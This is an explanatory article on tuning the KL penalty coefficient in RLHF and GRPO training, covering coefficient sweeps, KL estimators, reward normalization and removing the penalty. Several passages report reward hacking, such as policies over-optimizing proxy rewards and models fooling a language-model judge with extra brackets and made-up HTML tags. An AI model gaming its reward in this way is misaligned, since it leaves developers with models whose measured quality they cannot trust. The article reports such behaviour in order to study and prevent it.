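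Other results in the paper support this concern. In one run with the standard setup, 94% of the stories from the top-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, larger model to check the gold judge's finding that direct judges train better policies than judges that reason first. The larger model preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Neither result comes from the β sweep, but both show why a developer should also read samples and count repeated phrases.

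The same experiments include a case of over-optimization, in which the 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. This run used β = 0.02, which the sweep had shown to be stronger than necessary with a direct judge. A coefficient that is too large for one reward can therefore be too small for another.

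### The best coefficient varies with the reward model and the test

In an older study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence on the reward model. They used PPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, and measured the results on 11 benchmarks. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but with a 70-billion-parameter one, the policy tolerated a smaller β and scored higher there. They chose β = 0.05 for the smaller reward models and 0.0325 for the larger ones.

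With these settings and reward models trained on the same data, the average benchmark score rose from 56.8 before PPO to 62.2 with the smaller reward model and 62.8 with the larger. Most of the larger model's advantage came in math. The policy trained with it solved 58% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 53% for the policy trained with the smaller model.

Ivison and colleagues attribute the difference in β to over-optimization. They argue that a larger reward model has fewer errors to exploit, so the policy can safely move farther. Aouad and colleagues similarly find that a better-informed reward model justifies a higher KL limit. But Ivison and colleagues did not normalize the rewards, so the difference could also come from reward scale. If the larger model's scores varied 0.65 times as much as the smaller one's, 0.0325 and 0.05 would be the same penalty in different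 units. They report that their PPO runs were robust to differences in reward range, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Their pilot runs tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. They chose the largest of these for the smaller reward models, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. The sweep by Raychev and colleagues has the opposite problem. A best value at either end of the range is a reason to extend the sweep.

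The best β also differed between benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares chat responses, the policy did best at the smallest coefficient shown, but its math score fell at that setting. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so maximizing their scores produced responses that GPT-4 preferred. A developer who used AlpacaEval 2 alone as the gold reward would have chosen a penalty that was too weak for a general-purpose model.

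Training time had a similar effect. Ivison and colleagues extended their best run to three passes over the prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 score improved throughout, the math score peaked after one pass, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, peaked after half a pass. The best checkpoint, like the best coefficient, therefore depends on the test.

A developer can decide how to resolve such disagreements before the sweep begins, rather than after seeing the results. For example, the developer might commit to choosing the run with the highest gold reward among those that lose no more than two points on math and produce no more than 1% unsafe completions.

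### Imitating other coefficients with one trained model

Sweeps take a lot of compute. One PPO run by Ivison and colleagues took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, and sweeping five coefficients would take five such runs. Liu and colleagues developed decoding-time realignment, which takes less compute because it uses one trained model to approximate models trained with other coefficients.

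The method follows from the exponential tilt. Apart from normalization, the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference model's is exp(r/β), and raising that ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr/β). This is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^λ

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Setting λ = 0.5 approximates the effect of doubling the penalty, and λ = 2 approximates the effect of halving it. In the earlier two-response example, training with β = 1 multiplied the odds of a good answer by 2.718. Setting λ = 2 squares that factor to 7.39, which raises the share of good answers from 20% to 64.9%, the exact optimum for β = 0.5.

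Normalizing this formula over whole responses is impractical, so Liu and colleagues apply it to one token at a time:

1. Give both models the prompt and the response so far. Each produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.
2. For each token, add λ times the trained model's logit to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logit.
3. Convert the sums to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and normalizes them.
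4. Draw a token, add it to the response and repeat until the response ends.

This is an approximation, because choosing each token separately ignores how much reward the rest of the response could earn under the new coefficient. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model starts with A or B equally often. After A, half of its responses are good and earn 1, and all other responses earn 0. The optimal policy for β = 1 gives 47.5% good responses. For β = 0.5 the true optimum is 71.1%, but mixing token by token with λ = 2 gives 68.3%. The mixture amplifies the trained model's preference for A, but not enough to match a model trained with the smaller coefficient. Approximating a larger coefficient is more accurate in this example. With λ = 0.5 the mixture gives 35.9%, and the true optimum for β = 2 is 35.5%.

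Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a toy task, in which a small model earned reward only for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. They trained one model with β = 0.1 and compared mixtures at various values of λ with models trained at the corresponding coefficients. The rewards and distributions of summary lengths were similar.

Their main test used the TL;DR summarization task. They again trained one model with β = 0.1, then approximated the effect of coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a large Google model, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models were closely related, and in both cases reducing the penalty below 0.1 produced better summaries, which showed that the original penalty was too strong. For a version trained with DPO, the method instead indicated that the penalty should be stronger than the original.

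The agreement weakened when the imitated penalty was much weaker than the one used in training. On another measure, whether a model gives the preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token, the gap between mixtures and retrained models widened as λ rose above 1. A trained model differs from the reference model because of random errors as well as what it learned from the reward, and a λ of 10 multiplies both by ten in the logits. Training with the smallest β of interest and imitating stronger penalties is therefore safer than training with a large β and extrapolating to weaker ones.

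The method also helped with Zephyr-7B, a released chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 and found that the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was close to its peak at λ = 1 and nearly as high at λ = 0.5. They then retrained the model with β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but it kept more of the reference model's math ability and had a higher average on six other benchmarks. A somewhat stronger penalty was therefore a reasonable choice for this model.

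Liu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose, without adding anything. In one example, when they imitated a very strong penalty (β of about 9), the model hallucinated claims about student debt that were not in the list. At an imitated β of 0.05, it kept to the given arguments. At 0.02, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. This is only one example, but it shows the same model under-optimized at the highest β and over-optimized at the lowest.

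Mixing takes about twice the time and memory of normal text generation, since both models must run. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but performed worse. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixtures to find promising coefficients and then retraining only at those values. Retraining still matters because the formula assumes the trained model is the optimum for its β. If training stopped early, the mixture extends whatever the model had learned by then, which may differ from what a full run with a smaller β would learn.

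### Reading an example sweep

This table uses invented numbers for a chat model trained with PPO at five KL coefficients, with the reference model as a baseline. Each gold win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons with the reference model's responses. Each math score comes from 1,000 problems, and each safety score from one response to each of 1,000 harmful requests.

| β | KL divergence (nats per response) | Gain in proxy reward | Gold win rate | Math accuracy | Unsafe completions |
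|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 50% | 46% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 54% | 46% | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 63% | 46% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.6 | 72% | 45% | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 2.4 | 74% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.9 | 61% | 30% | 0.4% |

With β = 1, the policy has hardly moved. The gold judge prefers it slightly more often than chance, but more than three quarters of the unsafe completions remain. A developer who ran only this setting might conclude that the reward model was useless.

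Lowering β from 1 to 0.3 raises the gold win rate by 9 points and cuts unsafe completions by almost half, without lowering the math score. The policy gains 0.51 in reward for 0.98 more nats of KL, or 0.52 per nat. This lies between the two coefficients, so there is no sign that either run stopped early. In the later rows, the reward gained per nat is 0.17, 0.057 and 0.017, and each value also lies between the two coefficients being compared.

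With β = 0.1, the KL divergence, proxy reward and gold win rate all rise again. If the sweep had ended here, the best result would have been at the smallest coefficient, which is a sign of under-optimization. The developer would not know whether 0.1 was the right value or just the least harmful of three strong penalties.

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.03 raises the proxy reward by another 0.8, but the gold win rate gains only 2 points, about one standard error of the difference between the two runs. Math accuracy falls by 7 points, more than three standard errors. The drop in unsafe completions, from 10 in 1,000 to 4, could also be chance. Unless safety matters far more than math, β = 0.1 is the better choice. A run at about 0.055 could show whether a slightly weaker penalty improves the responses without lowering math accuracy.

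With β = 0.01, the proxy reward reaches its highest value while the gold win rate falls by 13 points, which is over-optimization. The rate of unsafe completions has stopped falling at 0.4%. If the reward model scores the remaining unsafe completions as safe, the developer must correct the reward instead of the coefficient.

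## Telling a strong penalty from other causes of small gains

A run that ends with a low KL divergence and a small gain in reward may have too large a β, but other problems produce the same result, and reducing β does not fix them. The learning rate may be too low, or the run too short. Good and bad responses may receive nearly the same reward. Or the policy may never sample the better behavior, so training cannot reinforce it.

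### Comparing a run with its predicted optimum

A developer can tell most of these cases apart by comparing the run with the best possible policy for its β. The estimators described earlier use samples from the reference model to predict that policy's reward and KL divergence.

Suppose four runs start from the two-response example, in which the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time. After each run, an independent judge finds that 29% of the answers are good. The numbers for the runs are invented:

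| Run | β | Predicted good answers | Predicted KL (nats) | Good answers, by training reward | Measured KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 29.2% | 0.024 | 29% | 0.024 |
| B | 0.2 | 97.4% | 1.45 | 29% | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 97.4% | 1.45 | 29% | 1.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 97.4% | 1.45 | 97% | 1.46 |

Run A matches its prediction, so the penalty is the limit. Longer training will not help, but a smaller β will.

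Run B falls far short on both measures. Its penalty would allow much more movement, so the likely cause is an optimizer limited by too few steps, too low a learning rate, or too few useful samples.

Run C moved as far from the reference model as the optimal policy did but gained little reward. A policy on the reward–KL frontier reaches 29% good answers with a KL of only 0.023 nats, so nearly all of run C's movement did not raise the reward. That movement may have changed the style or length of the responses, or it may be random drift from noisy updates.

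In run D the training reward rose as predicted, but the judge's scores improved little. The problem is the reward, and a smaller β would only make the policy optimize it more strongly.

The comparison also fits into one number. The identity that proved the tilt optimal can be rearranged to give the policy's distance from its optimum:

KL(π ‖ π*) = ln Z + K − r̄/β

Here K is the measured KL divergence, r̄ is the measured average reward, and ln Z comes from the reference samples. The result is 0.001 nats for run A, 2.0 for B, 3.5 for C and 0.03 for D. The formula divides r̄ by β, so small errors in the measured reward change the result more when β is small.

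A match is evidence that the penalty is limiting the gain only if a smaller β would predict a larger gain. If the reference samples contain no better responses, or all receive similar rewards, the predicted gain is near zero at every β and the run will match it. A developer can estimate the gain as β approaches zero by subtracting each prompt's average score from the best score among its samples, then averaging the differences across prompts. If a judge gives almost every response 8 out of 10, this estimate will be tiny and changing β won't help. If the differences are small but reliable, multiplying the rewards by a constant works as well as reducing β.

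### How far ordinary algorithms fall short

Real runs rarely match the prediction as closely as run A. Even after extensive tuning, the PPO, GRPO and DPO runs of Monteiro Paes and colleagues reached only 48% to 77% of the estimated limit. The table gives the largest gains within the range of their estimated frontier:

| Method | Gain on safety | Share of limit | Gain on summarization | Share of limit |
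|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | – | 0.387 | – |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The PPO figure for summarization leaves out two higher runs that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy. Repeating the PPO and GRPO runs with five random seeds gave broadly similar results, so bad luck does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that these algorithms get too few responses per prompt or that the rewards are poorly calibrated, but leave the question open. Shared parameters may also contribute, since best-of-N handles each prompt separately while training changes one model for all prompts. DPO had the further disadvantage of not being trained on the reward model's scores.

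Their sweeps also show that a low learning rate can produce small gains that look like the effect of a strong penalty. In DPO on the summarization task, with β = 0.1 and a batch size of 128, the gain was 0.072 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and 0.215 at 10⁻⁶. Reducing β to 0.01 at the lower learning rate raised the gain only to 0.105. A developer who saw only the run with a gain of 0.072 might have blamed β.

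On the safety task, the learning rate had the opposite effect. With β = 0.01, raising it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ cut the gain from 1.690 to 0.516. At the higher rate, raising β to 0.1 increased the gain to 1.358. With the weaker penalty, the policy probably moved far from the reference model for little reward, as in run C.

A run that reaches three quarters of its predicted gain may therefore be as close to its optimum as the algorithm usually gets. To check whether the penalty is still the main limit, a developer can train again with a smaller β and see whether the measured gain grows in proportion to the predicted gain. Suppose the predicted gain rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The penalty was limiting the gain in both runs if the measured gain rises from 0.15 to 0.34, but something else was if it stays at 0.15.

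Best-of-N sampling provides a check that needs no training. When rewards are 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, it achieves the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence from the reference model. In the two-response example, best-of-5 succeeds 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, slightly more than the 65% that the optimal policy reaches at β = 0.5. If a policy trained with β = 0.5 does much worse than best-of-5 sampling from its reference model, the cause is something other than the penalty.

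### The KL estimator and its place in the code

These comparisons assume that the code applies the penalty written in the objective, but it often applies a different one under the same β. InstructGPT subtracted the estimated KL divergence from the reward and treated it as a constant when computing gradients, while GRPO adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates through it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared the gradients that result. A correct penalty pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response with a strength of β · ln(π/π_ref). The table gives the strength for β = 1, with q again standing for π_ref/π. A negative number pushes the probability up:

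| Estimate | Where it enters | Policy's probability is 10 times the reference's | Policy's probability is a tenth of the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | Loss | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| q − ln q − 1 | Loss | 0.9 | −9 |
| Log-ratio | Loss | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are correct when the responses come from the current policy. The third is GRPO's usual penalty. It never exceeds 1 however much more common a response has become, but it grows very quickly for responses that have become rare.

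The version in the last row does not work as a penalty. Its gradient does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model this way with β = 0.5, the training curves nearly matched those of a run without a penalty. The second and third versions, with the same β, both kept the reward lower.

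*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested two KL estimates, the log-ratio and q − ln q − 1, each in the reward and in the loss. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math problems, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made several runs unstable. Runs with q − ln q − 1 in the reward partly or completely collapsed at every coefficient. This estimate is never negative, so it also penalizes responses that have become too rare and can push their probabilities further from the reference model's.

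The other two combinations, the log-ratio in the reward and q − ln q − 1 in the loss, trained stably, and both performed better with smaller coefficients. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on math tests with the log-ratio in the reward than with q − ln q − 1 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%.

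A sweep that uses one combination therefore can't set β for another. If the code puts the log-ratio in the loss, the developer can rule out a strong penalty whatever β is. Reusing responses from an older version of the policy causes a further error, and Liu and colleagues point out that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the weights that correct it.

### How normalizing rewards changes the coefficient

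GRPO's effective KL coefficient is β times the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it changes as the policy improves. For rewards of 0 and 1, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, follows this change through training. If each round finds the best policy for the current normalization, the next success rate is

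p_next = σ(ln[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] + 1/(β√(p(1 − p))))

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and σ is the logistic function. With p_ref = 20% and β = 1, the success rate goes from 20% to 75%, then to 72%, and settles at 68%. Without normalization, the optimum is 40%.

Mroueh's formula uses the true KL divergence. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyze the penalty that GRPO normally uses, with q − ln q − 1 in the loss. Its gradient matches that of the KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For large groups, the success rate settles where

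p = p_ref + √(p(1 − p))/β

Both formulas can be applied to the example with 20% success:

| β | No normalization, true KL | Normalized rewards, true KL | Normalized rewards, GRPO's usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 29% | 41% | 45% |
| 1 | 40% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 65% | nearly 100% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 97% | nearly 100% | 98% |

In the middle column, the success rate climbs to nearly 100% when β is below about 0.9. Once successes outnumber failures, each further gain shrinks the standard deviation, which weakens the penalty and allows more gains. GRPO's usual penalty prevents this because it grows steeply as wrong answers become rare.

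Group size matters too. With groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives 45% at β = 1 instead of 67%.

With large groups, GRPO's success rate also provably settles at 1/(1 + β²) or higher, provided the reference model's rate is above zero. For β = 0.04, the value in the DeepSeekMath run, this lower bound is 99.8%. If a GRPO run with that coefficient stalls at 50% on questions the reference model sometimes gets right, the penalty is very unlikely to be the cause. The proof leaves out clipping and treats a whole response as one choice, so the bound is only a guide to what real runs will do.

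In Mroueh's own experiment, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school math with β = 0.1 raised its average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%. The predicted rate at that coefficient, however, is nearly 100% for any question the reference model answered correctly in at least one of 50 samples. Success rates moved toward their predicted values but stopped short, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The model also had to generalize, because the predictions were for questions outside the training set. The success rate hardly moved on questions that the reference model never got right.

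PPO code often also normalizes, and the order of operations matters. If the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and then normalizes the result, β still sets the balance between reward and penalty. If it normalizes the reward first, the effective β depends on the reward's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 5, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.5 in the original reward units, so a developer could impose a strong penalty without noticing.

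### KL per token and per response

The predicted KL divergence is for a whole response, so if the training logs report KL per token, a developer must multiply that figure by the average response length before comparing the two.

Averaging over tokens can also change how strong a given β is. If the code subtracts β times the average KL per token from the reward for a whole response, β = 1 at 500 tokens penalizes each nat of whole-response divergence by only 0.002, and this penalty per nat shrinks as responses get longer.

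Summing over tokens can spread the penalty unevenly within a response. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a reasoning model's output into long passages that work toward an answer and short decisions about whether to accept it or try again. A 300-token solution adds 300 terms to the KL sum, while they count the decision that follows as a single term. They argue that the penalty therefore restricts how the model reasons far more than how it checks its work.

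A token adds almost nothing to the KL divergence if its probability hasn't changed, but a single decision that goes from a probability of 0.1% to 60% can add 3.5 nats. The number of terms therefore doesn't determine which part of the response contributes most. Logging the KL divergence by position can show, in a case like run C, whether the policy moved away from the reference model in its phrasing or in its answer.

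### When the model never tries the better behavior

A model that almost never abstains may keep answering every question after training, even though the reward favors abstention. The earlier calculations predict this for a large β, but it also happens when the penalty is weak enough to allow the change.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, 2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended math problems. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" −0.25, so abstaining had the higher expected reward whenever the model had less than a 37.5% chance of being right. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was certain. After training, wrong answers had fallen from 54% of problems to 34%, and abstentions from 0.03% to zero.

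Jha and colleagues blame insufficient exploration, saying the model answered "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. They sampled eight responses per problem, so if 0.03% of responses are abstentions, only about one group in 400 contains one.

The same model behaved differently on multiple-choice medical questions that included "I don't know" as an option. Before training, it chose that option 6.6% of the time. At that rate, 42% of groups contain an abstention. Abstention stayed at about 7% with a reward of −0.25 but rose to 78% with a reward of 0 and to 100% with 0.3.

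On the math problems, Jha and colleagues removed the obstacle by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" on questions it had answered wrongly. With the same reward of −0.25, it then abstained on 81% of problems, but its share of correct answers fell to 9%.

The formula for the optimal policy supports their explanation. On a problem the model always gets wrong, abstaining earns 0.75 more than answering. A model that initially abstains 0.03% of the time could abstain more than half the time with any β below about 0.09, even before GRPO's normalization weakens the penalty. Jha and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings, but they used the TRL library, and Vojnovic and Yun gave its default as 0.04 in early 2025. With that value, the model could abstain on nearly all such problems.

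The experiment does not fully separate the effect of a strong penalty from the effect of rarely sampling abstention. If the fine-tuned model also became the new reference model, the extra training made abstention both easier to sample and less heavily penalized. The final tests used only about 100 questions, so the true rate could be as high as 3% even when the measured rate was zero.

A developer can distinguish the causes by counting how often the behavior appears in the training samples. If it almost never appears, the problem is exploration, and reducing β alone is unlikely to help. If it appears regularly and earns more reward than the alternatives but does not become more common, the penalty is a more likely cause.

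### Checks in order of cost

1. **Read the code.** Find the KL estimator, its place in the reward or the loss, any normalization of rewards, and whether the code sums or averages over tokens. Convert β to units of reward per nat of whole-response KL.
2. **Read the logs.** If reward and KL were still rising at the last step, the run was too short. Count the groups in which every response got the same reward, and count how often the desired behavior appeared.
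3. **Sample the reference model.** Score about 1,000 responses to each of a few dozen prompts, then predict the gain at the current β and at a tenth of it. If both predictions are small, look at the reward or at exploration.
4. **Sample the trained policy.** Measure its KL per response, proxy reward and gold reward on the same prompts, and compare them with the prediction.
5. **Continue the run with the same β.** Try more steps first, then a different learning rate. If the reward rises substantially, the optimizer was the limit.
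6. **Train again with β cut to a third.** If the gain grows roughly as predicted, the penalty was the limit, and a full coefficient sweep is worth its cost.

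## Loosening the penalty or changing the reference model

Once a developer knows that the penalty is limiting a run, the simplest remedy is to lower β. If the reward is too unreliable for that, the developer can improve the reward, update the reference model during training, or start from a better reference model.

### Lowering the coefficient

A developer can lower the KL coefficient β partway through training and continue from the latest checkpoint instead of starting a new run, because the optimal policy depends on the reward, β and the reference model, regardless of the path training took.

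Some training code adjusts β automatically. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raises β when the measured KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Each update changes β by at most 2%, but the changes compound, so after 100 updates with the divergence well above the target, β is about seven times its initial value. Because the target determines how strong the penalty becomes, a developer who wants to loosen it has to raise the target, since lowering the initial β has little lasting effect.

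### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answer

Two open projects from early 2025 helped make it common to train reasoning models without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so limiting that distance is unnecessary. It also used a program to check answers, which avoided the errors of a learned reward model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) argued that the penalty restricts exploration by holding the policy near the base model. Removing the penalty also frees the memory and computation used by the reference model and leaves one fewer setting to tune.

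These are reasons to try removing the penalty more than proof that removing it helps. The DAPO paper adds its improvements one at a time and reports the score after each, but removing the penalty is not one of those steps. Developers still disagree about it. According to Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left the penalty out, while the Kimi K2 team kept it.

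Removing an already weak KL penalty produces small gains in controlled comparisons. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 41.48% before training, 53.37% after training with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001, and 53.97% with no penalty. The 0.6-point difference between the two trained models is about one standard error, given the number of test questions. A large difference would have been surprising, because β = 0.001 allows nearly perfect accuracy on any question the model sometimes gets right.

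Han and colleagues' own method got worse without the KL penalty, falling from 54.13% to 53.31%. The method adds a second reward for answers that are much more predictable with the question than without it, which favors short, relevant answers. Without the penalty, the average answer shrank from 602 tokens to 560, and Han and colleagues conclude that the second reward had begun to dominate the first. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the second reward alone cut accuracy from 53% to 21% and produced answers of about 84 tokens. The 0.8-point drop is small enough to be chance, but it fits a general pattern in which removing the penalty strengthens the effect of every part of the reward, including the parts that only roughly match the goal.

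Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, tested three coefficients on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AGPO is a variant of GRPO that punishes wrong answers more heavily than it rewards right ones. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer, in percent:

| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 |
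| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 |

Accuracy rose on all five tests each time the penalty shrank. The gains are small, but about as large as AGPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO, which Xu and colleagues ran with β = 0.005, scored 76.2% on MATH, 37.5% on Olympiad and 28.4% on AIME 2024. AGPO with β = 0.001 scored within 0.1 points of GRPO on each. Much of AGPO's lead in single-answer accuracy may therefore come from dropping the penalty. Xu and colleagues did not run GRPO at β = 0, which would have settled the question.

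They also observed that performance declined noticeably when training went on for hundreds of gradient steps with no penalty. A developer who drops the penalty should therefore keep testing saved checkpoints and be ready to stop training.

### The same change with a less reliable reward

The effect of removing the penalty depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the grade-school math test, with and without a penalty of β = 0.05. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored them from 1 to 5, with the correct answer in front of it. The figures are true accuracy on the test set:

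| Model | Reward | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5B | Program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B | Language model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B | Language model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program judged the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the language model was the judge, training without a penalty destroyed nearly all of the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw models in these runs without a penalty fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

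Slower learning probably explains the 8-point gap. A correct answer earned a reward of up to 2 in that experiment, so a KL coefficient of 0.05 should have allowed nearly perfect accuracy on questions the model could sometimes solve. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for the math tasks, and a smaller value might have narrowed the gap.

A reward can also be exact and still be wrong for the task. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to move through a simulated house until its view matched a target image. After fine-tuning on routes from an expert program, with written explanations of each step, the model succeeded on 24.8% of 500 test tasks. They then used GRPO with a reward for choosing the same next action as the expert. Success fell to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01. The share of stops that were in the wrong place rose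 from 2.4% before GRPO to 10.9% with β = 0.05 and 23.5% with β = 0.01.

The model had learned what the reward measured. With β = 0.01, it matched the expert's action 72.1% of the time on separate test steps. But a task takes up to 20 correct moves, and at that rate the chance of ten matches in a row is about 4%. The training examples also came only from the expert's routes, so the model never practiced recovering from a mistake. Matching the expert on single steps was the wrong measure, and a weaker penalty let the model optimize it more fully.

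Even when answers are checked reliably, training can raise accuracy on easy questions while lowering it on hard ones. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset without a KL penalty, accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, but accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. They did not run this experiment with a KL penalty, so it does not show whether one would have helped.

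Some reports of collapse at β = 0 concern a different penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without its KL term when reward came only at the end of a task. Those experiments had no separate reference model, and the KL term measured the distance from the recent policy that had generated the training responses. Like clipping, this penalty limits each update but not the total distance the policy moves.

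### Improving the reward so that a weaker penalty is safe

How much protection a KL penalty gives depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this by separating light-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare at least as fast as in an exponential distribution, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are more common than that.

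With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very large proxy reward while staying very close to the reference model. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t². One response in 100 million then has an error above 10,000, and the average error among those responses is 20,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains about 20 units of proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. Its gold reward need not improve. A policy that targets rarer, more extreme errors can gain more with less divergence, so no KL coefficient prevents this. In the exponential tilt, the normalizer Z is infinite for every β, and no optimal policy exists.

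With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the square-root rule limits the gain from errors at the same divergence to less than 0.15.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a smaller β always raises the average gold reward when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. The tilt's factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error factor does not change how the policy ranks responses by gold reward.

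They measured the tails of several open reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. It is less plausible that the errors are independent of the gold reward. If they were, the gold reward would keep rising as β fell, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Errors such as overrating flattery depend on the content of the response. A developer who wants to loosen the penalty should therefore look for systematic errors as well as extreme scores.

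A pessimistic reward model addresses both problems by giving low scores where it has little evidence. In a simple version, several reward models score each response, and training uses their average minus their standard deviation. A familiar response with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a reward of 1.9, while an unfamiliar one with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 1.5. This method penalizes only those departures from the reference model that the reward models cannot score reliably, whereas the KL penalty applies to any departure.

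*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes another approach, which fine-tunes the reward model against a policy that searches for high scores. The fine-tuning lowers the scores of the responses this policy finds unless the human comparisons support them. On TL;DR summarization, training with this reward and no KL penalty produced a good policy, even though the policy moved far from the original model. A pessimistic reward can have a drawback similar to that of a strong penalty, since it may underrate good responses that are unlike any in the comparisons.

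Ackermann and colleagues propose keeping the policy in regions where the existing reward is accurate. They argue that when a policy exploits an error in the reward, small changes to its parameters often make the reward drop sharply. Their method, gradient regularization, penalizes large gradients to steer training away from such policies. At each step it computes the gradient of the reward, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to correct the update. In one experiment this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

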